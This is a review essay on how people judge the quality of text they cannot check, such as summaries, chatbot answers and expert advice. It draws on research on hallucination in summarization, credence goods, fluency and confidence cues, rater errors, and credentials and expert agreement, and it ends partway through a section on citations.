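# How people evaluate the quality of text they cannot independently check

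## What it means to judge a text that cannot be checked

People often have to judge a text they have no practical way to check. They read a summary instead of the report, a translation instead of the original, or a specialist's letter on a subject they never studied, and still decide how far to believe it. Research on how they decide, and how often they decide well, is scattered across psychology, economics and computer science.

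Suppose a manager reads a one-page summary of a long report on whether her company should move its warehouse, and she will never open the report itself. By the end of the page, she has still formed an opinion of the summary, perhaps that it is careful or a bit thin, and she must have based that opinion on something other than a comparison with the report.

This manager lacks time. The report is in a shared folder, and with a free afternoon she could compare the two. Other readers lack the source, as when minutes are the only record of a meeting. Others lack expertise, like someone who has a translated contract and the Japanese original but cannot read Japanese. The difference matters in practice, because a person who cannot read the original gains nothing from having it attached, and an extra week is no use without an original. Often a reader lacks more than one of these. A patient with a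 chatbot's answer about two medicines may have no source, no knowledge of pharmacology and only ten minutes before the shop closes. She could ask an expert, but she would then have to choose one, which is also hard.

"Quality" also covers several properties, and a text can have some without the others. Suppose the report puts the saving from the move at €2 million a year, and the summary repeats that figure. The summary is *faithful* because it matches the report, but it is *accurate* only if the move really would save €2 million. If the consultants used out-of-date rents and the true figure is €1.4 million, the summary is faithful but wrong. Had the summary's writer spotted the mistake and put in €1.4 million without saying so, the summary would be accurate but no longer faithful. A summary can also be true and faithful in every sentence without being *complete*, for example if it omits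 that the saving depends on a lease nobody has signed yet. *Usefulness* depends on the reader's purpose. A good account of the consultants' method is little use to a manager who needs to know when the saving would start. Usefulness seems to be the only one of these qualities she can judge for herself, and only partly, because she won't notice that a caveat is missing if she has never heard of it.

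People confuse accuracy and faithfulness most often, and researchers on automatic summarization had to distinguish them early. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries of them. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system of the time produced a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. Another system's summary described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor, which nothing in the article supported. All the machine summaries of that article were fluent and on topic, so a reader without the article had little basis for spotting the errors.

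Maynez and colleagues sorted such errors by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses something in the document, as with Khan's supposed past in office. An *extrinsic* one adds something the document does not contain, such as the name Nigel. Some extrinsic additions are true. The journalist's own summary correctly dated the election to 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. The researchers reported no consensus in their field on whether such additions are faults, but they favored allowing those that are factual and improve the summary. In their sample, more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong, though these figures describe systems from 2020 and are now out of date. The distinction is still useful, because anyone who asks whether a summary is "right" must first decide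 whether to check it against the document or against the world.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can find out their quality, and the classification fits the manager's position rather well. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces it to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 separated *search goods* from *experience goods*. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as a coat, before paying for it, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only after consuming it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer may be unable to determine even after using it. Their example, quoted in *Contesting fake news* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2025), was the removal of an appendix. The operation helped only if the appendix was diseased, and a patient who feels fine afterwards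 cannot tell whether it was.

Dulleck and colleagues point out that the literature uses the term "credence good" in two senses. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how well they fare afterwards. A car owner can see that the car runs again after a repair, but not whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. Organic vegetables and dolphin-safe tuna are standard examples. Informational text mostly fits the second sense. A manager who asks for a summary knows she wants it to be faithful and complete, but she cannot tell from reading it whether it is.

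Some text is easier to judge. A reader can assess a page's layout at a glance, and a recipe or a set of directions is close to an experience good, because following it shows whether it works. Much of what people read for information cannot be tested this way. A wrong date in a history of the Hanseatic League has no consequences that would alert the reader. When there are consequences, they are hard to interpret. If the warehouse move goes badly, the cause may be a poor summary, a good summary of a poor report, or a rise in diesel prices. And if the manager distrusts the page and throws it away, she will probably never learn that it was right. Suppliers can therefore put less effort into the aspects of quality that readers cannot see.

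Whether a text is a credence good depends on the reader as much as on the text. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may have no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of physicians and their families. That gap could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if doctors are more careful with patients who can check. Similarly, a shipping broker who reads about port delays will know from her own work by the next afternoon whether the story was correct. Nearly everyone else has to trust the story, and would have had little reason to read it if they already knew about the delays independently. Readers can still make partial checks. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the old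 advice to ask the mechanic for the part he replaced, which shows at least that he replaced something. In the same way, a reader can take two minutes to look up one figure from a summary in the full report.

### When a cue is worth using

A reader who cannot observe quality has to infer it from what she can observe. A *cue* is any observable feature that she takes as a sign of quality, such as polish, length, a confident tone or a footnote. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) defines the equivalent for AI systems as any information that can contribute to a user's judgement of trust. The definition is deliberately broad because people also respond to prominent features with no bearing on quality, such as the look of the interface. The paper also describes how readers who lack the ability or motivation for close scrutiny rely on rules of thumb. It does not treat this as a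 failing in itself. Nobody can scrutinize everything, and some rules of thumb are well founded.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave the standard description of such judgements in 1956. In his *lens model*, a judge infers something unseen from imperfect cues. Each cue has a *validity*, which is how strongly it relates to the unseen thing, and a *utilisation*, which is how much weight the judge gives it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which uses the model to study how language models imitate survey respondents, describes the central question as how closely validity and utilisation align. A reader can misjudge a text by relying on a cue with low validity or by ignoring one with high validity.

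Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what validity amounts to for a single cue. For polish it reads:

P(accurate | polished) = P(polished | accurate) × P(accurate) ÷ P(polished)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the texts a reader meets are accurate, and that 90% of the accurate texts and 45% of the inaccurate ones are polished. Out of 1,000 texts, 720 accurate ones and 90 inaccurate ones are polished, so when the reader sees that a text is polished, she can raise her estimate that it is accurate from 80% to 89%. Lack of polish is much stronger evidence of inaccuracy than polish is of accuracy, since only 80 of the 190 unpolished texts, or 42%, are accurate.

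Now let polish become cheap, so that 95% of accurate texts have it and 95% of inaccurate texts have it too.

| Texts (out of 1,000) | Accurate | Inaccurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, while polish takes effort | 720 | 90 | 89% |
| Unpolished, while polish takes effort | 80 | 110 | 42% |
| Polished, once polish is cheap | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| Unpolished, once polish is cheap | 40 | 10 | 80% |

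Polish no longer helps the reader judge accuracy, because it now appears in 95% of both accurate and inaccurate texts. A *diagnostic cue* is one that occurs more often in good text than in bad, and its usefulness depends on the ratio between the two frequencies, not just on how common it is in good text. When polish appeared in 90% of accurate texts and 45% of inaccurate ones, it doubled the odds that a text was accurate, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 20% of texts were accurate, the same doubling would raise the probability that a polished text was accurate to just 33%.

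The reader has no access to the information in the table. A polished page looks and reads the same after the change as before it. To notice that polish no longer indicates accuracy, she would need to know how often inaccurate texts are polished, which is hard to find out for someone who cannot check texts.

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, let people produce fluent prose with very little effort. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million scientific preprints and scored the complexity of their writing from sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers written without LLM help, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue. Among papers that showed statistical signs of LLM help, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published.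 The study found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Its detector works from abstracts and makes mistakes, the data stop in June 2024, and the design cannot establish cause. Publication also depends on other readers' judgement, so it is not a verified measure of quality.

Hiring markets offer a harder test of how people judge text, because researchers can see whether the work was completed. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before LLMs spread, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring about as much as a $26 lower bid, where bids ran from $30 to $250. This was reasonable because tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. Economists, following Michael Spence, call such tailoring a *costly signal*,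 which carries information because it takes able workers less effort to send. Once LLMs were in wide use, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. In a simulated market without the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Employers noticed to a fair extent when the cue stopped being informative, which counts against the idea that readers rely on such cues forever. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters at a click. The correlation between tailoring and a callback fell by 52%, starting in the first month, and employers gave more weight to workers' past record instead. Employers who had hired recently in the same field adjusted more than newcomers did. Cui and colleagues suggest this may be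 because they knew the pool of applicants better. If so, the manager with her summary is worse placed than either group, because employers compare dozens of letters for one job and later see whether the work arrives, while she has only one page and no later result to judge it by.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A reader who must accept a text as right or reject it as wrong can err by accepting a wrong text (*false acceptance*) or rejecting a right one (*false rejection*). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong texts that she accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right texts that she rejects.

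Suppose a reader of the 1,000 invented texts described earlier believes only the polished ones. When polishing a text takes effort, she accepts 90 of the 200 wrong texts (45%) and rejects 80 of the 800 right ones (10%). She makes 170 mistakes, compared with 200 if she believed everything. When polishing becomes easy and she keeps her rule, she accepts 190 wrong texts and rejects 40 right ones. She then makes 230 mistakes, 30 more than if she believed everything.

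Counting mistakes treats accepting an inaccurate text and rejecting an accurate one as equally bad, but they seldom are. If accepting a wrong dosage is nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a reader should want better than a 90% chance that the text is accurate before she acts on it. Even when polish was informative, it raised that chance only to 89%. She would reject the text with or without the cue, so even a diagnostic cue doesn't help her with this decision.

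Observing readers is not enough to measure either rate. When polish takes effort to produce, the reader who judges by polish accepts 81% of all texts. A second reader who accepts 81% of texts at random would look the same in a survey of how much people believe, but she would accept 81% of the wrong texts, compared with 45% for the first reader. Only someone who knows which texts are wrong can detect this difference. A study of false acceptance therefore needs to check every item, against the facts to measure accuracy or against the original document to measure faithfulness.

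The same requirement appears under other names in research on AI advice. In the usage that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews, *over-reliance* means accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also considers the person's initial answer. It counts over-reliance only when someone gives up a correct answer for wrong advice, not when someone who was already wrong follows wrong advice. Figures based on the two definitions are therefore not interchangeable.

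Quizzes suit this kind of measurement because every question has a settled answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. The 23 players were experienced competitors, so these low rates don't show how well a manager would judge a summary. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, even these players failed to use a correct suggestion far more often, with the rate of under-reliance rising to 64.5%.

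Gor and colleagues also found that coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question predicted whether an AI answer was correct, but the players' trust was more strongly associated with surface similarity and the presence of quotations.

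## How ease, confidence, length and polish affect perceived accuracy

Students, online volunteers and paid raters, who are more typical readers than quiz champions, also respond to how a text is written. Researchers usually measure this effect by changing one feature of a text's prose and comparing how much people believe the two versions. The claims stay the same, so any difference in belief must come from that feature.

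This method measures how much weight readers give a cue, but not the cue's validity, because the two versions are equally accurate.

### Ease

*Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Psychologists have found in many settings that people are more likely to judge a statement true, and are surer of that judgement, when it is easy to process. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes the same tendency among readers of popular science, where researchers call it the *easiness effect*. In an earlier experiment on this effect, non-experts read short arguments for causal claims about medical issues, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Those who read the familiar words agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own verdict and felt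 less need to consult an expert. Effects in these studies have generally been medium to large.

The most worrying of these results is that readers became less interested in consulting an expert. Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" makes a sentence easier to read, but the reader knows no more cardiology than before, so she is no better able to judge a claim about what causes heart attacks.

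Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, give two possible explanations. Readers who follow an account easily may conclude that the subject itself is simple, and so overrate their ability to judge it. Alternatively, the ease may make the account feel familiar, which readers take as a sign of truth. If misjudged complexity were the whole explanation, telling readers that a topic is complicated should remove the effect, but Salzmann and colleagues report that such warnings removed only part of it. Familiarity may account for the rest, though some readers may have ignored the warning.

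The 2021 experiment by Scharrer and colleagues tested claims on which readers already had an opinion. The 43 participants were students at German universities who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words. Two blamed a human cause, such as methane emissions, and two blamed a natural one, such as cycles in solar activity. The claim itself was always in plain words, and only the supporting explanation was easy or difficult. Afterwards the students gave ratings from 1 to 7, with these averages:

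| Rating | Human cause, easy text | Human cause, difficult text | Natural cause, easy text | Natural cause, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in judging from present knowledge | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

When the claim matched the students' beliefs, ease made a significant difference to all four ratings. The reported test statistics imply effects of about 0.5 standard deviations for agreement, 0.7 for the wish to rely on an expert and 0.8 for the author's credibility, using the standard deviation of the difference between each student's ratings of the two texts. When the claim contradicted their beliefs, ease made no significant difference. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a claim that contradicts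 people's beliefs reminds them how little they know, much as a difficult text does. With only 43 students, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect, and the evidence that belief altered the effect on agreement was borderline (p = 0.066).

The students had also rated their agreement with each claim before reading about it. Average agreement with the human-cause claims barely changed after an easy text, from 5.58 to 5.63, but fell from 5.30 to 4.79 after a difficult one. On these averages, jargon lowered belief more than plain words raised it. An argument that a reader cannot follow gives her no new support for its conclusion, but it also gives her no reason to believe the conclusion less, as these students did. They seem to have been aware of the difficulty, since more than a third mentioned how comprehensible the text was when explaining their verdict on a difficult one, compared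 with 14% or fewer after easy texts.

Neither finding shows how often readers accept false claims, because nobody scored the readers' verdicts as right or wrong. The closest evidence comes from an experiment, reviewed by Salzmann and colleagues, in which researchers wrote easy and difficult versions of plausible but false scientific claims. Readers found the easy versions more persuasive, even when the claims were labeled as disputed by fact-checkers.

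Salzmann and colleagues found the effect in animated videos too. Their 179 participants watched either plain-language summaries of studies or ordinary scientific abstracts, and those who watched the plain summaries rated the research as more credible and felt better able to evaluate it. In an earlier study of written summaries, which Salzmann and colleagues cite, people who read the plain versions felt more able to decide without an expert but were also more interested in opening the full paper. The extra belief does no harm if a simplified account is correct, but readers may also accept a wrong one and see no reason to ask anybody else.

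### Technical features that raise credibility

Some research has found the opposite. Salzmann and colleagues describe a *scientificness effect*, in which readers find texts more credible when they have features of scientific writing, such as references and details of method. In the study that named the effect, people rated such texts as both more scientific and more credible. Later results are mixed. Some studies support this finding, while in others readers found the easier text more credible.

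The experiments may conflict less than they appear to, because they change different things. Some replace ordinary words with jargon, which can stop a reader from following the argument. Others add a sentence on method, which leaves the argument intact and suggests that somebody did the work. Suppose the summary of the warehouse report mentions that the consultants compared rents at fourteen sites over six months. The manager can follow that, and it may reassure her. If the summary refers instead to "a hedonic decomposition of the rental gradient", she may stop following it and trust it less. Technical detail may therefore help for as long as the reader still grasps the main point. That is an inference from the studies' designs, and testing it would take an experiment that varied comprehension and scientific detail separately.

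A detail about method also gives readers better reason to trust a text than a long word does, because it commits the writer to something another person could check, even if these readers never will.

### Confidence and caution

In two studies, readers who judged scientific findings to be more tentative tended to find the article reporting them less credible. Flemming, Feinkohl and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science*, gave 48 people an article about treating severe depression with deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. According to the article, six of seven patients had improved, but the study had no control group and researchers needed larger samples. The correlation between how tentative readers judged the findings to be and how credible they found the article was −0.42. In the second study, 61 students read a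 slightly adapted article, and the correlation was −0.39.

These readers seem to have counted the remarks about sample size against the article, whereas an expert would probably count them in its favor because they describe the evidence correctly. But the evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest, because everyone within each study read the same article and only their impressions of its tentativeness varied. Part of the correlation also comes from the questionnaire. In the first study, the tentativeness scale included a reverse-scored item on whether the researchers had drawn correct conclusions, and readers who thought they had would naturally rate the article as credible too.

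Before reading the article, participants in the first study read an introduction that stressed either the benefits or the risks of the procedure. The more conflict they saw between the two texts, the more tentative they judged the findings and the less they trusted the article.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. To vary how confident the texts sounded, they asked the models for an authoritative and persuasive tone in some and a cautious and uncertain tone in others. Other instructions asked for long technical words or short simple ones, and one set didn't specify a style. The raters never saw these instructions. Paid online raters supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked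 specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. For each kind of error, the researchers then checked 300 examples themselves.

| Style the model was told to use | Texts in which raters marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one | Lowest possible false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
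| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If 24.6% of the assertive texts contained a factual error and raters marked 2.2%, they caught 9% of the wrong texts (2.2 ÷ 24.6) and accepted the other 91%, assuming every mark was correct. They accepted more if any marks were mistaken.

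The assertive texts contained about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones, yet raters marked fewer than a third as many errors in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. In this collection, then, raters took a confident tone as a sign of accuracy when it was a sign of inaccuracy. The same happened with faithfulness to the material in the request. Raters said that 2.6% of the assertive texts and 8.5% of the cautious ones misrepresented it, while the researchers put the figures at 19.3% and 14.6%.

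Hosking and colleagues checked 300 texts, about 60 for each style, so their error rates are rough. They also acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains part of their better record. Models given the cautious instruction also refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% without it, and the table leaves those refusals out. The models date from 2023 and are long out of date, but there is no obvious reason why readers would have become less susceptible to a confident tone since then.

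These raters could check facts, and their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. When they rated summaries, they could also see the original article on the screen. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, which gave them little reason to spend ten minutes checking a doubtful date. Someone who couldn't check would have to judge accuracy from the tone and their own knowledge alone.

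Raters marked factual errors about equally often in texts with simple and complex wording, but the researchers found them less often in the complex texts. That difference amounts to only about four texts, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, complex wording was a weak sign of accuracy that the raters failed to use.

Raters' overall scores for a text rose with its assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and, less strongly, with its complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is uncertain, because good answers may sound more assured. This uncertainty matters when developers train models on such scores.

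An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone could influence a judgement about facts. The researchers mixed 900 texts with some responses that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly called these responses irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in them, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression and then infer particular faults from it. If so, people asked whether a text is accurate may instead report how good it seems overall.

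A high overall score is also weak evidence that a text is true. When a separate group scored the same texts by whatever criteria they liked, refusals to answer lowered scores the most, and factual errors and unfaithfulness had much less influence.

### Spelling mistakes and capital letters

Small faults of form can also shape a general impression. In *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020) used nine passages of advice about multiple sclerosis, written like posts on an unmoderated health forum. They made four versions of each: one clean, one with five misspellings, one with five words or phrases in capitals, and one with both sets of faults. The misspellings left the meaning plain, as with "yu" for "you". The 301 participants, all in the UK, each rated one version of every passage for trustworthiness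 from 0 to 100, where a trustworthy statement was one they would be prepared to act on. The researchers did not mention their interest in spelling.

Misspellings lowered a passage's score by 8.9 points on average, and capitals lowered it by 6.4. Together they lowered it by 14.3, close to the sum of the separate penalties. This suggests that readers weighed several cues together instead of stopping at the first, because a reader with a simple rule, such as distrusting anything careless, would have taken off nothing more for the second kind of fault.

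The readers' ratings also depended on what the passages claimed. Differences in content among the nine passages changed the ratings by up to nearly 27 points, about twice the penalty for both kinds of fault. So content affected the ratings more than form did, even on an unfamiliar medical subject. Witchel and colleagues did not test whether the passages were true, so it is unknown whether the readers judged the content well.

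It is also unclear how well spelling indicates accuracy outside the experiment. Witchel and colleagues suggest that readers might penalize misspellings because they imply that the writer lacks education or ability, or took little trouble. Either could be associated with wrong claims. But the researchers note that doctors' discharge summaries are full of misspellings, and a patient who marked down her own hospital's letter for that reason would be making a mistake. Polished text is also now easy to produce, so a false story need not contain any misspellings.

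### Length and layout

Length is harder to assess because a longer answer may be better. It can include an exception or a second option that a shorter one leaves out. In the texts Hosking and colleagues collected, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

Every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. Suppose each claim in an answer independently has a 2% chance of being false. An answer with 10 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 40 claims has a 55% chance. The expected share of false claims is 2% in both, so the longer answer is no worse for a reader who wants a general picture. But a reader who will follow every step, as with instructions for taking two medicines, is much more likely to act on a mistake if they choose the longer answer.

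In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Two analysts then looked for what the evaluators had missed. One question was about the rights of bus passengers after a delay. Gemini answered in 1,551 words, ChatGPT in 914 and LeChat in 386. The analysts did not find that quality rose with length, but LeChat's short answer was also flawed because it relied on the rules for flights.

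The evaluators still kept asking for more. One complained that an answer was too brief, although the analysts considered it clear and complete. Another objected that a chatbot had named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, when the question had asked for one. Evaluators tended to treat irrelevant detail as a bonus and also gave credit for the number of references. When a question mentioned a nonexistent UNESCO charter, Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes to it. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction.

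They also had trouble separating their criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when their real complaint was that it lacked depth. This resembles the general impression that Hosking and colleagues describe, and it suggests that length could affect perceived accuracy by making an answer seem thorough and therefore correct.

The study was very small, and the evaluators and analysts all belonged to the research team. The answers also differed in many ways besides length, so the study cannot isolate the effect of length. Oliveira and colleagues connect their observations with research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), which they say found that users trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate. Phrases such as "I am sure" also raised trust.

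Layout had less influence in the one direct comparison. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 English speakers four short encyclopedia-style texts, on topics such as Canada and malware. Some people saw them as ChatGPT conversations, some as Wikipedia pages and some as plain text. They rated the texts about equally credible in all three formats. The study ran in July 2023, when many participants had never used a chatbot. It compared whole designs, so it does not show whether headings or bullet points within a text make readers trust it more.

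### When clearer prose does not bring more trust

In the same experiment, each person read equal numbers of texts from Wikipedia and from the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Readers found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging, but they rated both kinds as equally competent and trustworthy. The equal ratings were reasonable, because Huschens and colleagues had checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major factual errors. For the same reason, the experiment could not show whether clear prose would have kept readers from noticing a mistake.

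Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found something similar among specialists. They had GPT-3.5 improve passages from research papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, using requests that researchers commonly make, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in language processing then each compared 20 pairs of original and edited passages, without being told which was which. They preferred the edited passages for clarity, by 0.38 standard deviations, and for excitement, by 0.26. For trustworthiness, the preference was only 0.10 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

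Some readers clearly found the original passages more trustworthy, while others favored the edited ones. Miletić and Falk also interviewed five participants, who mostly criticized machine-assisted writing, although the ratings overall tended to favor it. This was a pilot study, and the researchers chose pairs in which the two versions differed markedly, so an ordinary edit may have less effect.

Both results seem to conflict with the easiness effect, in which clearer texts were also more credible. The reason may be how difficult the harder text was in each study. The climate students believed explanations less when they were full of unfamiliar technical terms and abbreviations. A Wikipedia introduction or a paper in one's own field is already readable, so making it somewhat clearer may add little trust. Ease also depends on the reader. The edited passages generally used longer and more complex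 words than the originals. Specialists still found them clearer, but readers from outside the field might not.

None of the specialists had to judge whether an edited passage was accurate or kept its author's meaning. But Miletić and Falk noticed that the model often removed references when it polished a passage. Such an edit can make a paragraph read better while removing the details someone would need to check it.

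## Judging by citations, credentials and authorship

A reader can also judge a text by who wrote it, who agrees with it and which sources it cites. These cues seem sounder than polish or length because they connect the text to people who may know the subject. But the reader then has to decide which people to believe, and someone who can't judge the text may not be able to judge them either.

### Choosing between two experts

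Philosophers call this the *novice/expert problem*. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asked how a layperson should decide which rival expert is the most credible. Suppose the patient with the two medicines asks two pharmacists, and one says it is safe to take them together but the other says it isn't. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments each expert offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

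A patient could start with the arguments. If one pharmacist explains that the same liver enzyme breaks down both drugs, she can follow the explanation but can't tell whether it is true or whether it matters at her dose. Goldman allowed that a novice may learn something from how a debate goes, for example if one expert answers every objection and the other cannot. But a skilled debater can do well while being wrong, and Hosking and colleagues' raters mistook a confident tone for accuracy. Someone reading a single page has no debate to watch and sees only the objections its writer chose to mention.

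Credentials record the judgement of *meta-experts*, people who know who is an expert in a field. A pharmacist's license shows that an examining board once found him competent. That would help a patient choose between a pharmacist and a neighbor, but when two pharmacists disagree, both have a license, and a general qualification rarely settles a dispute over one point. The patient also has to know which boards are strict. Someone outside the field may find it hard to distinguish a real institute with an impressive name from an invented one.

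Track records look more promising, because an outsider can sometimes check an expert's result without being able to do the work. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. Few people can check an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Much informational text is a credence good, meaning that readers can't verify its quality even after reading it, so they can judge a writer's record only against what they already know.

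### Interests, honesty and perceived expertise

A conflict of interest is easier for a layperson to understand than pharmacology. Most people can see why a pharmacist might recommend a drug if its maker pays him. The payment gives him a motive to mislead, but he may still be right. If two pharmacists disagree and rival drug makers pay them both, knowing about the payments doesn't help the patient decide whom to believe.

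Readers respond strongly to such information when they have it. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015), 137 people in Germany read a short blog entry about a neurology study, followed by six descriptions of people who might have written it. They rated each possible author on pairs of opposites such as "competent–incompetent" and "honest–dishonest". The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more trustworthy authors.

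| Description of the author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, three semesters into a medical degree | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognized professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Researcher whose colleagues reported that he withheld contrary findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Researcher who pledges to publish all his data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Researcher accused of releasing a poorly tested drug for profit | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
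| Researcher who wants science to benefit patients and society | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

The researcher who withheld findings scored 1.15 points lower on expertise than the one who shared his data, although both were university neurologists. The student scored only 0.37 points lower on integrity than the professor. Doubts about an author's honesty therefore reduced his perceived expertise much more than a lack of training reduced his perceived integrity.

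The lower expertise rating makes more sense as a guide to whether to believe the blog entry than as a measure of what its author knows, because hiding a result doesn't reduce anyone's knowledge of neurology. A well-informed author who conceals contrary findings may mislead readers more than a student who reports what he has learned. In an earlier study in the same paper, Hendriks and colleagues had to drop the pair "reliable–unreliable" from their questionnaire because it belonged to two dimensions, which suggests that readers don't equate reliability with knowledge alone.

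The experiment made the task easy because each person rated all six authors in one sitting and the descriptions included the accusations explicitly. Readers of summaries and chatbot answers seldom learn who paid for the text or what its writer left out, so even those who would judge conflicts of interest correctly may lack the information to do so.

### When agreement is evidence

If three more pharmacists agree that the medicines are safe together, the patient will probably feel reassured. Goldman argued that such agreement adds little when the experts are not independent, as when a guru's followers repeat whatever he says.

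Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the patient initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the combination is safe. The first pharmacist calls it safe 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't, so his approval multiplies the odds by 4 and raises her estimate to 80%. If a second pharmacist is equally accurate and works out the answer himself, his approval multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises her estimate to 94%. But if he always repeats the first pharmacist's answer, he would have agreed whether or not the combination was safe, so his approval multiplies the odds by 1 and her estimate stays at 80%. It would still be 80% if fifty more pharmacists repeated the same answer.

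Most real cases fall between full copying and full independence. If the second pharmacist copies half the time and thinks for himself the other half, he will agree with a correct "safe" 90% of the time and with an incorrect one 60% of the time. His agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises her estimate from 80% to 86%. To make this adjustment, she would need to know roughly how much he copied, and outsiders rarely know that. For example, ten websites that make the same claim may all have taken it from one press release.

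The philosopher David Coady replied that a follower's agreement can still count, because the follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. Suppose a nurse always defers to one pharmacist because she has seen his advice work out for twenty years. She has no separate opinion about these two medicines, but her deference gives the patient new evidence that he is reliable. This seems right, but her deference supports the pharmacist in general, so the patient should count it only once, however often she repeats his advice. It also helps only if the patient knows how the nurse made her choice, since people who follow a guru because their friends do can look much the same to an outsider.

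Another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, has argued that some fields offer outsiders no independent test. Nguyen's main examples are moral and aesthetic matters. People who know no engineering can see that a bridge stands up, but these fields have no such result to look at, and recognizing good judgement in someone else takes good judgement. A person whose taste is slightly off will tend to choose teachers who share the fault, and may get worse by learning from them.

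Much informational text is less isolated than Nguyen's cases. If the warehouse move saves €2 million, the saving should show up in the accounts, even if other causes make it harder to see. But whether a history of the Hanseatic League gives Lübeck too much weight is closer to Nguyen's cases, because an outsider has little to go on except what other historians think.

### What citations do to trust

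A citation can make a text more credible when the reader knows nothing about the writer, or when the writer is a chatbot, because she recognizes the newspaper or journal cited. She can also follow the link, which gives citations an advantage over polished writing as a sign of quality.

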